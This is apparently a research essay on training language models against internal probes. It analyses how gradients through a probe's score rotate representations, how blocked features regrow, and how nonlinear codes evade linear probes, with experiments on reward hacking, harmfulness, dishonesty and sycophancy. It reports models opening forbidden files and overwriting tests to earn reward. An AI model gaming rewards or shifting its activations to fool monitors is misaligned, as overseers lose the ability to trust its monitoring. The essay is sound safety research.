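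Some probes are even easier to shift. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) proves that linear probes fitted by least squares without regularisation amplify directions in which activations vary little and correlate with the concept only spuriously. Such a probe can have very large weights. If its weight vector has length 10, moving an activation by 0.4 along that vector changes the score by 4, a shift equal to 0.0016% of the variance.

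Later layers may not keep such a probe's direction from moving either. Emneby and colleagues tested, in a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, whether changing the activations along a probe's direction had the expected effect on the output. Moderate regularisation improved the result, but too much made it worse. A probe can therefore detect a concept along a direction that the model hardly uses, and moving that direction would do little harm to the task.

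### What a KL penalty leaves free

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) examines how far a model's outputs determine its final activations. It considers models in which the probability of a token y after a text x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation and g(y) is a vector for the token. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, the final activations of one are an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

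But even a linear transformation can break a readout. Take f(x) = (2, 1) and g(y) = (3, 0), whose inner product is 6. Swapping the coordinates in both gives (1, 2) and (0, 3), and the inner product is still 6. If the second model makes this swap everywhere, its outputs are identical and the KL divergence is 0. A readout along (1, 0), however, gives 1 instead of 2, because the first coordinate now holds the value that was in the second.

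A small but nonzero divergence guarantees even less. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small, even though no linear transformation comes close to matching their activations. They make the token vectors very long, so that both models put nearly all the probability on the same token regardless of how each model arranges the other tokens.

These proofs show only that such models exist, and a fine-tuning run that starts from the base model might never reach one. In synthetic experiments, wider networks also tended to learn more similar representations. The theorem shows that a KL penalty permits a rotation, but something else in the loss would have to cause it.

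The argument from later layers has the same gap, because those layers train too and can rotate along with the harm direction.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let c(y) be the readout's score for an answer y, and suppose the developer wants to minimise the average score of the answers that the model writes:

J = Σ π(y) c(y)

Both factors depend on the model's weights. The weights determine the probability π(y) of each answer, and they also determine the activations from which the readout computes c(y). The product rule gives

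∇J = Σ c(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇c(y)

and since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is

∇J = average of c(y) ∇log π(y) + average of ∇c(y)

The average of c(y) ∇log π(y) is the policy term, which changes what the model writes. The average of ∇c(y) is the direct gradient, which changes the score of a fixed text. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives this kind of split for any objective in which the same parameters affect both which sample is drawn and what score it gets.

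Suppose the model answers a dangerous question harmfully half the time and refuses otherwise. The harmful answer scores 4 and the refusal scores 0, so the average score is J = 0.5 × 4 = 2. Training can lower J to 1 by making the harmful answer half as likely, or by lowering the score of that same answer to 2. The objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

A KL penalty does distinguish between them, but the wrong way round. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.25 gives a divergence of

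0.25 log(0.25/0.5) + 0.75 log(0.75/0.5) = 0.13

whereas lowering its score costs nothing if the output probabilities stay the same. The penalty can therefore favour the solution that breaks the readout.

The direct gradient also pushes activations in the direction that changes the score most for a given distance moved, because the gradient of v·x with respect to the activation x is v itself.

An ordinary loss contains neither term, so it may move the harm direction, but only as a side effect of improving something else. A readout stays valid in ordinary training partly because nothing rewards changing its score. Putting the score in the objective removes that protection, which is why premise 2 fails as a general claim.

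### Detaching the score

A developer can remove the direct gradient by detaching the score, which means treating c(y) as a fixed number when computing the update, so that only the policy term remains. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that this makes a large difference. Suppose an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task as cheating. Very few of the other 16 will be cheating attempts that the probe missed, so rewarding them mostly rewards honest attempts. But if the loss includes the score with its direct gradient, the easiest way to lower the score is to rotate the activations slightly.

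The argument is convincing for the start of training, but the few cheats the probe misses can matter a great deal later. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts cheat and the probe catches 49. Cheating earns a reward of 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, while a flagged attempt loses 1. Under the KL-penalised objective from earlier, with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an undetected cheat relative to an honest attempt by e⁷, or about 1,100. The odds rise from 1:50 to roughly 22:1, so about 95% of attempts are undetected cheats.

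This requires the missed cheats to have something in common that the model can learn to repeat. It also depends on the rewards, because undetected cheats would remain at about 2% of attempts if honest attempts earned as much as cheating. Nanda's condition is useful because the risk depends on how much the task favours cheating over the honest solution.

Detaching doesn't freeze the representation either. The model uses the same weights to write and to compute its activations, so every update can change the score of a fixed text, as Fel and colleagues point out. These changes are no longer aimed at the score, but they can still accumulate. Scoring answers with a frozen copy of the starting model keeps the training score from drifting this way, but a readout on the model being trained could still fail.

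### A blocked feature grows back

Fel and colleagues study what happens to the concept if training suppresses the readout's direction, using an extreme case in which later layers cannot access that direction at all. They treat this case as the limit of a very strong penalty.

Their model has two linear layers. In the simplest version, the input consists of a wanted feature c and an unwanted feature u, which are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The first layer turns them into hidden activations z = W(c, u). A projection P removes the direction that encodes u, leaving h = Pz, and the output is ŷ = w·h, where w here denotes the output weights. The best prediction includes a term βu, so the task rewards using u.

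Let δ = ŷ − y be the error, and let Wᵤ be the column of W that determines how u enters the hidden activations. With a squared loss, gradient descent changes this column at the rate

−Pw · average(δu)

Just after the block, the prediction lacks the term βu, so the average of δu is −β. The column therefore grows along Pw at an initial rate of ‖Pw‖β. Pw is the part of the output weights that survives the block, so the output already uses this direction to read c. The existing output weights can therefore read the new encoding, which begins to grow at the first step.

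For example, let W be the identity matrix, so that z = (c, u), and let the target be y = 1.5c + 2u, so that the output weights are (1.5, 2) and β = 2. Blocking the second coordinate leaves Pw = (1.5, 0), so Wᵤ initially grows along the first coordinate at a rate of 1.5 × 2 = 3. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes Wᵤ from (0, 1) to (0.03, 1). The output's coefficient on u rises from 0 to 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.045, which equals the learning rate times the initial rate given by the general formula, ‖Pw‖²β = 4.5. If the output weights stay fixed, the coefficient reaches about 1.8 after 100 steps, 90% of its original value.

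The original readout, which reads the second coordinate, returns 0 for every input when applied after the block. A refitted readout can find u in the first coordinate, where it is mixed with c. Before the block, the second coordinate contains u unchanged, because that part of W receives no gradient. The original readout would work perfectly there, but it would not show what the output depends on.

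Fel and colleagues found the same pattern in the waterbird task when they trained all of DINOv2. The direction for the background barely moved under ordinary training, but when they penalised the classifier's sensitivity to that original direction, the model represented the background along a new one.

Training has more ways to rebuild the feature in a residual network, because every block below the projection receives a gradient that pushes it to write u back into the stream. Only in the last of these blocks does the output weights' contribution to the blocked direction stay fixed.

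### When regrowth stops

Regrowth stops when the error no longer correlates with u. In the example, this happens when u's coefficient returns to 2. If the task never rewarded u, then β = 0 and nothing grows back.

If u is correlated with the wanted features, the model can recover part of its lost accuracy by relying more on those features. Fel and colleagues find a fast phase and a slow phase, assuming that the model learns both kinds of feature equally fast. The ratio of the two rates is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so for ρ = 0.9 the fast phase is 19 times faster. By the end of the fast phase, about 95% of the extra loss caused by the block is gone, even though the model's reliance on u has recovered to only about half its original level.

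Stopping at that point would keep much of the block's benefit, so short training can help in the way premise 2 suggests. But stopping early only postpones the regrowth, and it has essentially no benefit for an uncorrelated feature.

### How repeated refitting can produce a nonlinear code

When a blocked feature regrows along a new direction, that direction can be blocked too. In a linear model, repeating this removes more and more of the wanted features, because each new encoding shares a direction with them. With a nonlinear layer above the block, the feature can regrow in another way.

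Suppose c and u are each either 1 or −1, independently, and the model stores their product, m = cu. The average of m is 0 whether u is 1 or −1, so a linear readout of m can't detect u, and a linear block has nothing to remove. A later layer that also has access to c can compute

mc = c²u = u

and recover the feature exactly. ReLU units, which replace negative values with 0, already produce a rough version of this code. A unit that receives c + u contains the term ½(|c + u| − |c − u|), which always has the same sign as cu. If c = 3 and u = 1, the term is 1, and if u = −1, it is −1.

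Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block below the projection and one above it. They refitted the projection to the current direction of u at regular intervals and measured how well new probes could predict u from the activations after the projection.

| | Refitted every 10 steps or fewer | Refitted every 20 steps or more |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in u that a linear probe explains | at most 1.4% | 90–93% |
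| Task accuracy just after a fresh projection | 80% | about 50% |

The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with u and 65.2% without it. With frequent refits, the model still used u almost fully. A linear probe found almost no trace of u, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of its variance. With slower refits, u returned in linear form each time, and the next projection removed some of the wanted features along with it.

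The nonlinear code was present before the first refit, but it grew slowly. The linear code regrows quickly because the output already reads along Pw, while the nonlinear code helps little until a later layer learns to decode it. Frequent refits remove the linear code before it can fully recover, so the model eventually relies on the nonlinear one. Removing the block above the projection reduced accuracy to chance, because a linear output can't decode the product.

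The table shows one run per interval. In a similar experiment with five runs, refitting every 20 steps was already enough to produce the nonlinear code, so the threshold depends on the setup.

This gives some support to Nanda's worry that training a model against a regularly retrained probe could make its representations hard to probe, whereas a new probe would probably still work after training against a frozen one. But the result comes from a toy network with a hard projection. In their language-model experiments, Fel and colleagues saw little sign of a nonlinear code even when they refitted the probe after every update.

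### What the linear model leaves out

The two-layer model generates no text, so it has no policy term and can't show whether a model would change its behaviour instead of its representation. c and u also start in separate directions in it, whereas features in a real model overlap. Because it blocks a direction completely, it doesn't show what happens under a moderate penalty that the model can trade off against task performance.

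The model also does not allow for training that makes a concept easier to detect. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) suggests that this can happen, because preference training on a probe preserved the detectability of toxicity while supervised fine-tuning did not. The paper does not establish why.

Rewarding a wanted concept creates a different problem. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, uses internal features to supervise open-ended tasks where correct answers are hard to specify. Rewarding a concept doesn't block any direction, so the regrowth argument doesn't apply. But if the developer leaves in the direct gradient, it pushes activations towards a higher score, even on texts that lack the concept.

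Suppose a readout should detect honesty, with honest answers scoring 2 and dishonest ones −2, and the training loss is −log σ(score). The gradient of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude σ(−score), which is 0.12 for the honest answers and 0.88 for the dishonest ones. The dishonest answers' scores therefore rise about seven times as fast, and the gap between the two groups narrows. The readout then fails by labeling dishonest answers as honest, whereas training against an unwanted concept would make the readout miss real cases of that concept.

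Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a design that would avoid a direct gradient from the reward to the representations being read. He argues that human compassion already works somewhat like a reward for a wanted concept, because believing that a friend is happy is itself rewarding. On his account, the brain updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward doesn't directly change the beliefs that trigger it. Even with this separation, the reward will reinforce any way of fooling the readout that arises by chance. Language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way, so a reward for honesty can also change the activations that the honesty readout uses.

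## What happens when the readout is part of the training signal

Researchers can isolate the effect of the direct gradient by training a model against a readout twice, once letting the gradient flow through the score and once using the score only as a reward. Fel and colleagues ran this comparison for reward hacking and for harmful answers. In both cases, the direct gradient caused most of the damage to the original readout, but a refitted readout still worked. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a plain reward penalty can also lower a readout's scores, so removing the direct gradient doesn't guarantee that the original readout stays valid.

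### Reward hacking in a number game

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend. To study it, Fel and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target. The target itself is in a file that the prompt tells the model not to open. A correct solution after n attempts earns 0.8 + 0.2/n. The model can earn the full reward without opening the file, because the target is always the lowest number in the interval and the model can learn this by playing.

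Within ten updates of ordinary training, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15% of games to opening it in all of them, and no longer produced honest solutions.

The researchers then added a penalty based on a linear readout at layer 19, which distinguishes forbidden tool calls from permitted ones. They took the readout's highest score in each game, standardised it within a group of 32 games, and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward. In one version, they read the score from the model being trained and treated it as a constant. In another, they also let the gradient flow through the score. In a third, they ran the text through a separate frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, with its own readout.

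Within about ten updates, all three versions stopped the model from opening the file, and it ended up solving 96–98% of games without it. The change carried over to chess puzzles that also came with a forbidden solution file. The starting model opened that file 30% of the time, while the models trained with a penalty on Countdown opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

The original readout lost the most accuracy in the version trained with the direct gradient. To keep the text fixed, Fel and colleagues ran the same held-out games, played by the starting model, through each checkpoint. The readout's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of forbidden calls caught and the share of permitted calls passed, began at 0.98. After 150 updates, it was 0.57 with the direct gradient, close to guessing, and 0.87–0.90 in the other versions. Refitted readouts scored 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint.

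The drop to 0.87–0.90 is sizable, since the error rate rose from 2% to 10–13%. But this range includes the version scored by a separate model, where changes to the policy's own activations can't affect the score of a fixed text. So much of the drop is probably a side effect of reinforcement learning in general. Some of it could also come from an offset, as in case D of the earlier table, because balanced accuracy depends on a threshold.

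The design of the penalty may also have limited the damage. Fel and colleagues made the penalty smaller when the task rewards within a group were similar, and it vanished when all 32 rewards were equal. Once the model solved nearly every game, the penalty put little pressure on the readout.

### Harmfulness as the only reward

In the harmfulness experiments, the readout's score was the entire reward, apart from a KL penalty. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and the edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 50 updates on 32 harmful prompts each. For the version with the direct gradient they used a method from Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which adds this loss for each token of an answer:

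max(0, 1 + score)

For the reward-only version, they gave each token a penalty equal to the harm scores from that token onwards, with later scores counting less:

penalty at token t = scoreₜ + γ·scoreₜ₊₁ + γ²·scoreₜ₊₂ + …

Training then made tokens with a high penalty less likely, without a gradient through the scores themselves.

With the direct gradient, the original readout's AUROC on the 1,000 held-out BeaverTails answers fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64, whether the researchers kept the training readout fixed or refitted it after every update. A new linear readout reached 0.84–0.86 on the same trained models. When they used the same readout's score only as a reward, the original readout's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86, close to the 0.87 of a model trained without a harm penalty.

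The two versions differ in their loss functions as well as in the gradient. To address this, the researchers ran another experiment, starting with a loss that used a frozen copy's score and could change the model only through its token probabilities. They then added the direct gradient from the original readout. On Mistral, this lowered the readout's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67, and on Llama it fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

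A stronger push against harmful behaviour doesn't explain the difference either. At the selected checkpoints, a reward from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness on a standard set of dangerous requests from about 0.7 to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The direct gradient reduced it only to 0.16 on Mistral and 0.19 on Llama. So the reward changed behaviour more and damaged the readout less, although it also made the models refuse more safe requests (14–20%, against 2–10% with the direct gradient). Across all penalty strengths, the original readout ended between 0.52 and 0.74 with the direct gradient and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen-copy reward, but each setting had only one random seed.

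### Rotation and the loss of the original readout

The difference-of-means direction for harmfulness rotated in all of these runs. With the direct gradient, it rotated by up to 62° on Mistral and 58° on Llama. With the frozen-copy reward, it rotated by about 50° on Mistral, but the original readout still had an AUROC of 0.84.

How could 50° do so little harm when 62° went with a near-total failure? As a rough guide, suppose the readout points along the old difference of means, the noise is equal in every direction, and the gap between harmful and safe answers keeps its length as it turns. The part of the gap along the readout then shrinks by the cosine of the angle. An AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to Φ(1.13), so the predictions are

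after 50°: Φ(1.13 × 0.64) = 0.77

after 62°: Φ(1.13 × 0.47) = 0.70

The real readout did better than this after the reward and worse after the direct gradient. The reward seems to have added a new component to the concept while leaving most of the old gap, as in case A. The direct gradient seems to have removed the old gap. These figures are only a rough check because the real noise isn't equal in every direction. They do fit the earlier argument that the direct gradient pushes activations along the readout.

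Readouts fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, even though the loss was applied at layer 19, because the gradient also passes back through the earlier layers.

Longer training made the failure much worse. After 400 updates with the direct gradient, the original readout on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it usually scored safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Refitted linear readouts still reached 0.83–0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear readouts added only 0.02–0.04, about as much as in a model trained without the harm penalty, so there was little sign of the nonlinear code that appeared in the toy network.

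The loss function may explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5 instead of stopping there. It reaches zero only for tokens that score below −1, and the researchers applied it only to answers to harmful prompts. Suppose that token scores average 1 on harmful answers and −1 on safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. To get about 97.5% of harmful tokens below −1, training has to move their average to −3. If the safe answers stay where they are, the harmful ones now score 2 lower on average, and the AUROC for single tokens is

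Φ(−2/√2) = 0.08

### Why Libon and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion

Libon and colleagues let the gradient flow through the readout and still concluded that their training preserved monitoring. They tested refitted readouts, so their results don't contradict those of Fel and colleagues.

When the training readout was fixed, its loss went to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on the same kind of test. Updating the readout after each training step reduced harmfulness much further. Training Qwen3-14B against readouts for dishonesty raised its honesty score on MASK, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere. The score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear readout per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

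After training, new linear readouts had an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, almost the same as before. This passes level 2 of the monitoring levels listed earlier, though it also allows some of level 4 because Libon and colleagues report the best layer. When Fel and colleagues repeated the method for harmfulness and tested the readout from before training, its AUROC was 0.64 on Mistral and 0.52 on Llama at the selected checkpoints. The two papers can both be right about the same training method, but the second result is the relevant one for a developer who deployed a fixed monitor.

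Refitting the readout also requires trustworthy labels. For dishonesty, Libon and colleagues used examples in which a model had been told to deceive. If a new readout separates these examples from honest ones, the trained model still represents the difference in such text. But the readout might still miss lies the trained model tells without being told to, which are the lies a monitor is meant to catch.

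### Scoring with a frozen copy

When a frozen copy does the scoring, the trained model can change the score only through its text. Fel and colleagues ran this version for much longer than 50 updates. The frozen copy protected the original readout, which still had an AUROC of 0.85 on the trained Mistral after 400 updates and 0.86 on the trained Llama after 1,000. But the training still overoptimised the score. The answers deteriorated into long moralising passages and repeated refusals, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, compared with 98% before training.

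*Features as Rewards* trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own factual errors, using readouts on a frozen copy to judge whether each retraction or correction was good. After training, the researchers generated 32 candidates for each error and used the readouts to choose the best one. The chosen candidates were right about equally often whether the readouts ran on the frozen copy or on the trained model.

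This suggests that the readouts still ranked candidates in a similar order. However, the test used one seed, and it can't detect an offset like the one in case D because it depends only on the ranking. The paper leaves open whether stronger optimisation would change the result.

A frozen readout also keeps whatever errors it had at the start. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined a lie detector's scores on different answers to one question. The scores depended strongly on whether an answer was true, but also somewhat on spurious cues, so training on such scores rewards those cues as well as truth. According to Libon and colleagues' summary of the literature, whether a model becomes more honest or merely scores better depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and the regularisation.

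### Toxicity under preference training

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A linear readout at layer 20 scored the replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the lowest-scoring reply to each comment over the highest-scoring one. All the scores came from the starting model before training, so this setup effectively uses another frozen-copy readout. For comparison, a second model was trained on pairs ranked by an ordinary text classifier.

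The study then tested three kinds of readout: those used to rank the replies, others fitted before training but not used in it, and refitted ones.

| Replies ranked by | Toxic replies after training | AUROC, training readouts | AUROC, unused readouts | AUROC, refitted readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One readout | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten readouts | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

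All three models became less toxic, from a starting rate of 23%, and toxicity was easier to detect after training on a readout than after training on the classifier. The paper suggests that DPO favors keeping the features the readout uses because the model has to tell preferred and rejected replies apart. But training on pairs ranked by a toxicity classifier should have a similar effect.

The differences may also be noise. The study used one seed, and in the classifier row the refitted readouts did worse than the old ones, even though a new readout could have matched them by copying the old direction. The study also fitted its readouts to the model's own replies. If it tested them on new replies from each trained model, the texts differed between the rows, and the few toxic replies that remained in one model may have been harder to classify.

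The paper also reports supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments with the readout's predicted probability of toxicity added to the loss. Although the direct gradient was present here, the training readouts' AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.942–0.958 compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. Refitted readouts reached 0.957–0.973.

That is a far smaller loss than Fel and colleagues found, and the shape of the penalty could be one reason. The derivative of a predicted probability p with respect to the underlying score is p(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the penalty has little effect on the texts with the highest predicted probabilities. The loss function from Libon and colleagues has a derivative of 1 for every token that scores above −1. The penalty in the toxicity study also did little to limit toxicity, which rose from 22% to 35% during fine-tuning,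 compared with 38% without the penalty. A direct gradient can therefore leave a readout mostly intact when it is too weak to change the model's behavior much.

### Sycophancy and a penalty on use

Fel and colleagues applied a different kind of pressure to sycophancy, here a model's tendency to change its answer when a user challenges it. DPO had made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, although a language model acting as judge found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples. The researchers repeated the DPO stage on the 7B model with an additional penalty, the average of

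[ (∇s(x)·v) · (x·v) ]²

where v is the direction for sycophancy at layer 17 and s is the model's preference for the chosen reply over the rejected one. The first factor is the sensitivity to the direction, and the second is the readout's score. The penalty targets the use of the concept, but training can also reduce it by lowering the score.

The model kept the benefits of DPO without becoming more sycophantic. The AUROC of the original readout fell from 0.981 to 0.931, though ordinary DPO may account for some of the drop. A refitted linear readout classified every test example correctly. This isn't surprising, because the test replies came from ten fixed templates and a new readout could succeed by recognising their wording.

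In the bird classification task, the researchers multiplied the gradient through the score factor x·v by a number ρ, which they varied across runs. Setting ρ = 0 removes this gradient, and ρ = 1 gives the usual penalty. At low ρ, the original readout for the background worked as well as it did after training without a penalty. Above a critical value of ρ, it suddenly failed, and this value was lower for stronger penalties. Only ρ changed between runs at a given penalty strength, so this is some of the clearest evidence that the direct gradient causes the readout to fail, although it comes from an image model.

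### Drift under a plain reward penalty

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to solve programming problems in an environment where it could also earn the reward by overwriting the tests. They used ten seeds and 400 updates of 256 answers each. A readout at layer 22 of the model being trained scored every answer from 0 to 1, and no gradient flowed through the score. An answer that scored above a threshold lost as much reward as a correct solution earned.

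To separate changes in the text from changes in the activations, they ran the same answers through the trained model and the starting model and computed

drift = (score on the trained model's activations) − (score on the starting model's activations)

One readout was fitted to general examples of deception, and another to answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to overwrite the tests.

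| Readout | Runs | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General deception | ten seeds | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Same task | the three seeds that supplied its data | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Same task | seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

Most runs trained with the general readout still learned to hack the reward. The readout's scores began to drift only after hacking was common, so the drift didn't make hacking possible in the first place. The readout for the same task suppressed hacking on both repeated and new seeds, but on the new seeds its scores drifted as much as the general readout's. The lack of drift on repeated seeds has little practical value, because a developer would have to run the whole training once without a monitor and then repeat it with the same data in the same order.

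The penalty seems to have caused the drift, although the Countdown experiment suggested that reinforcement learning changes activations in any case. When Wong and colleagues dropped flagged answers from the update instead of penalising them, there was no drift, even in runs where hacking still emerged. Across their settings, a larger penalty relative to the rest of the reward went with more drift, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). The drift was also largest at layer 22, the monitored layer, and smaller at layer 18. Layer 9 didn't drift, and the scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A general side effect of training would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

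The paper doesn't establish how a reward without a direct gradient does this. The policy term may make low-scoring answers more likely partly by moving the model's activations towards those that usually accompany such answers. That shift could also affect other texts.

### Does a reward without the direct gradient move representations?

Wong and colleagues present their result as contrary to an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which had linked such drift to a direct gradient. It also seems to conflict with the good results that Fel and colleagues got from rewards. (Researchers who deliberately try to defeat monitors have also reported shifted representations when the readout's score was the main part of the reward.) The experiments differ in almost every respect:

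| | Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Fel and colleagues, harmfulness | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| Original readout | linear, layer 19 | linear, layer 19 | nonlinear with attention, layer 22 |
| Main runs | 150 updates of 512 games | 50 updates of 32 prompts | 400 updates of 256 answers |
| Texts for the test | games by the starting model | existing BeaverTails answers | answers by the model in training |
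| Measure | balanced accuracy | AUROC | average change in score |
| Result without the direct gradient | 0.98 to 0.87–0.90 | 0.87 to 0.84–0.86 | −0.24 with the general readout |

The conflict comes partly from the measures, because AUROC can stay stable while scores drift. The general readout of Wong and colleagues had a threshold of 0.48. Suppose an answer that overwrites the tests scores 0.60 and an honest one scores 0.30. If both scores fall by 0.24, to 0.36 and 0.06, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the monitor now misses the hack. Balanced accuracy in Countdown could have revealed such a shift, and it did fall somewhat.

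Drift also doesn't always make a monitor less accurate. In one run with a low threshold, the readout at first flagged about 60% of answers, and all of these were false alarms because the model never learned to hack. The readout's scores then drifted down by about 0.2, and the false alarms almost disappeared. The monitor had become more accurate on those answers, though it might have missed a real hack if one had appeared later.

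The test texts may matter even more. Fel and colleagues used texts the trained model hadn't written, which keeps the comparison clean, whereas Wong and colleagues used the kind of answers the penalty had acted on. If drift is concentrated on such answers, a readout could pass a test on old examples and still fail on the model's current behaviour, which is what a deployed monitor has to work on.

Run length is a limited explanation for these results. Wong and colleagues trained on 102,400 answers per run, not far above the 76,800 games in the Countdown experiment. The main harmfulness runs were much shorter, with at most 12,800 answers. Fel and colleagues extended some of them to 400 and 1,000 updates without losing the original readout, but the reward in those runs came from a frozen copy, so they don't show what would happen in a long run whose reward comes from the model being trained.

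The type of readout could also contribute. The readout in the programming experiments has a small neural network that weights some tokens more than others, so its score can change in more ways than a linear readout's. But nobody has compared the two types in the same run.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper's headline. In experiments that compare training with and without a direct gradient through the readout, removing that gradient greatly reduces the damage to the original readout. A reward penalty can still shift the scores, at least for one small model and a nonlinear readout. An experiment in the programming environment could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty. It would compare training with the live readout as a reward, with a frozen copy as a reward, and without any penalty, using a linear and a nonlinear readout in each case. Every checkpoint should process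 the same labelled answers, taken from both the starting model and late in training. Reporting the average drift, the AUROC and the detection rate at the old threshold would then distinguish a shift in scores that preserves the ranking from a real loss of the concept, and show how much of either comes from the penalty.
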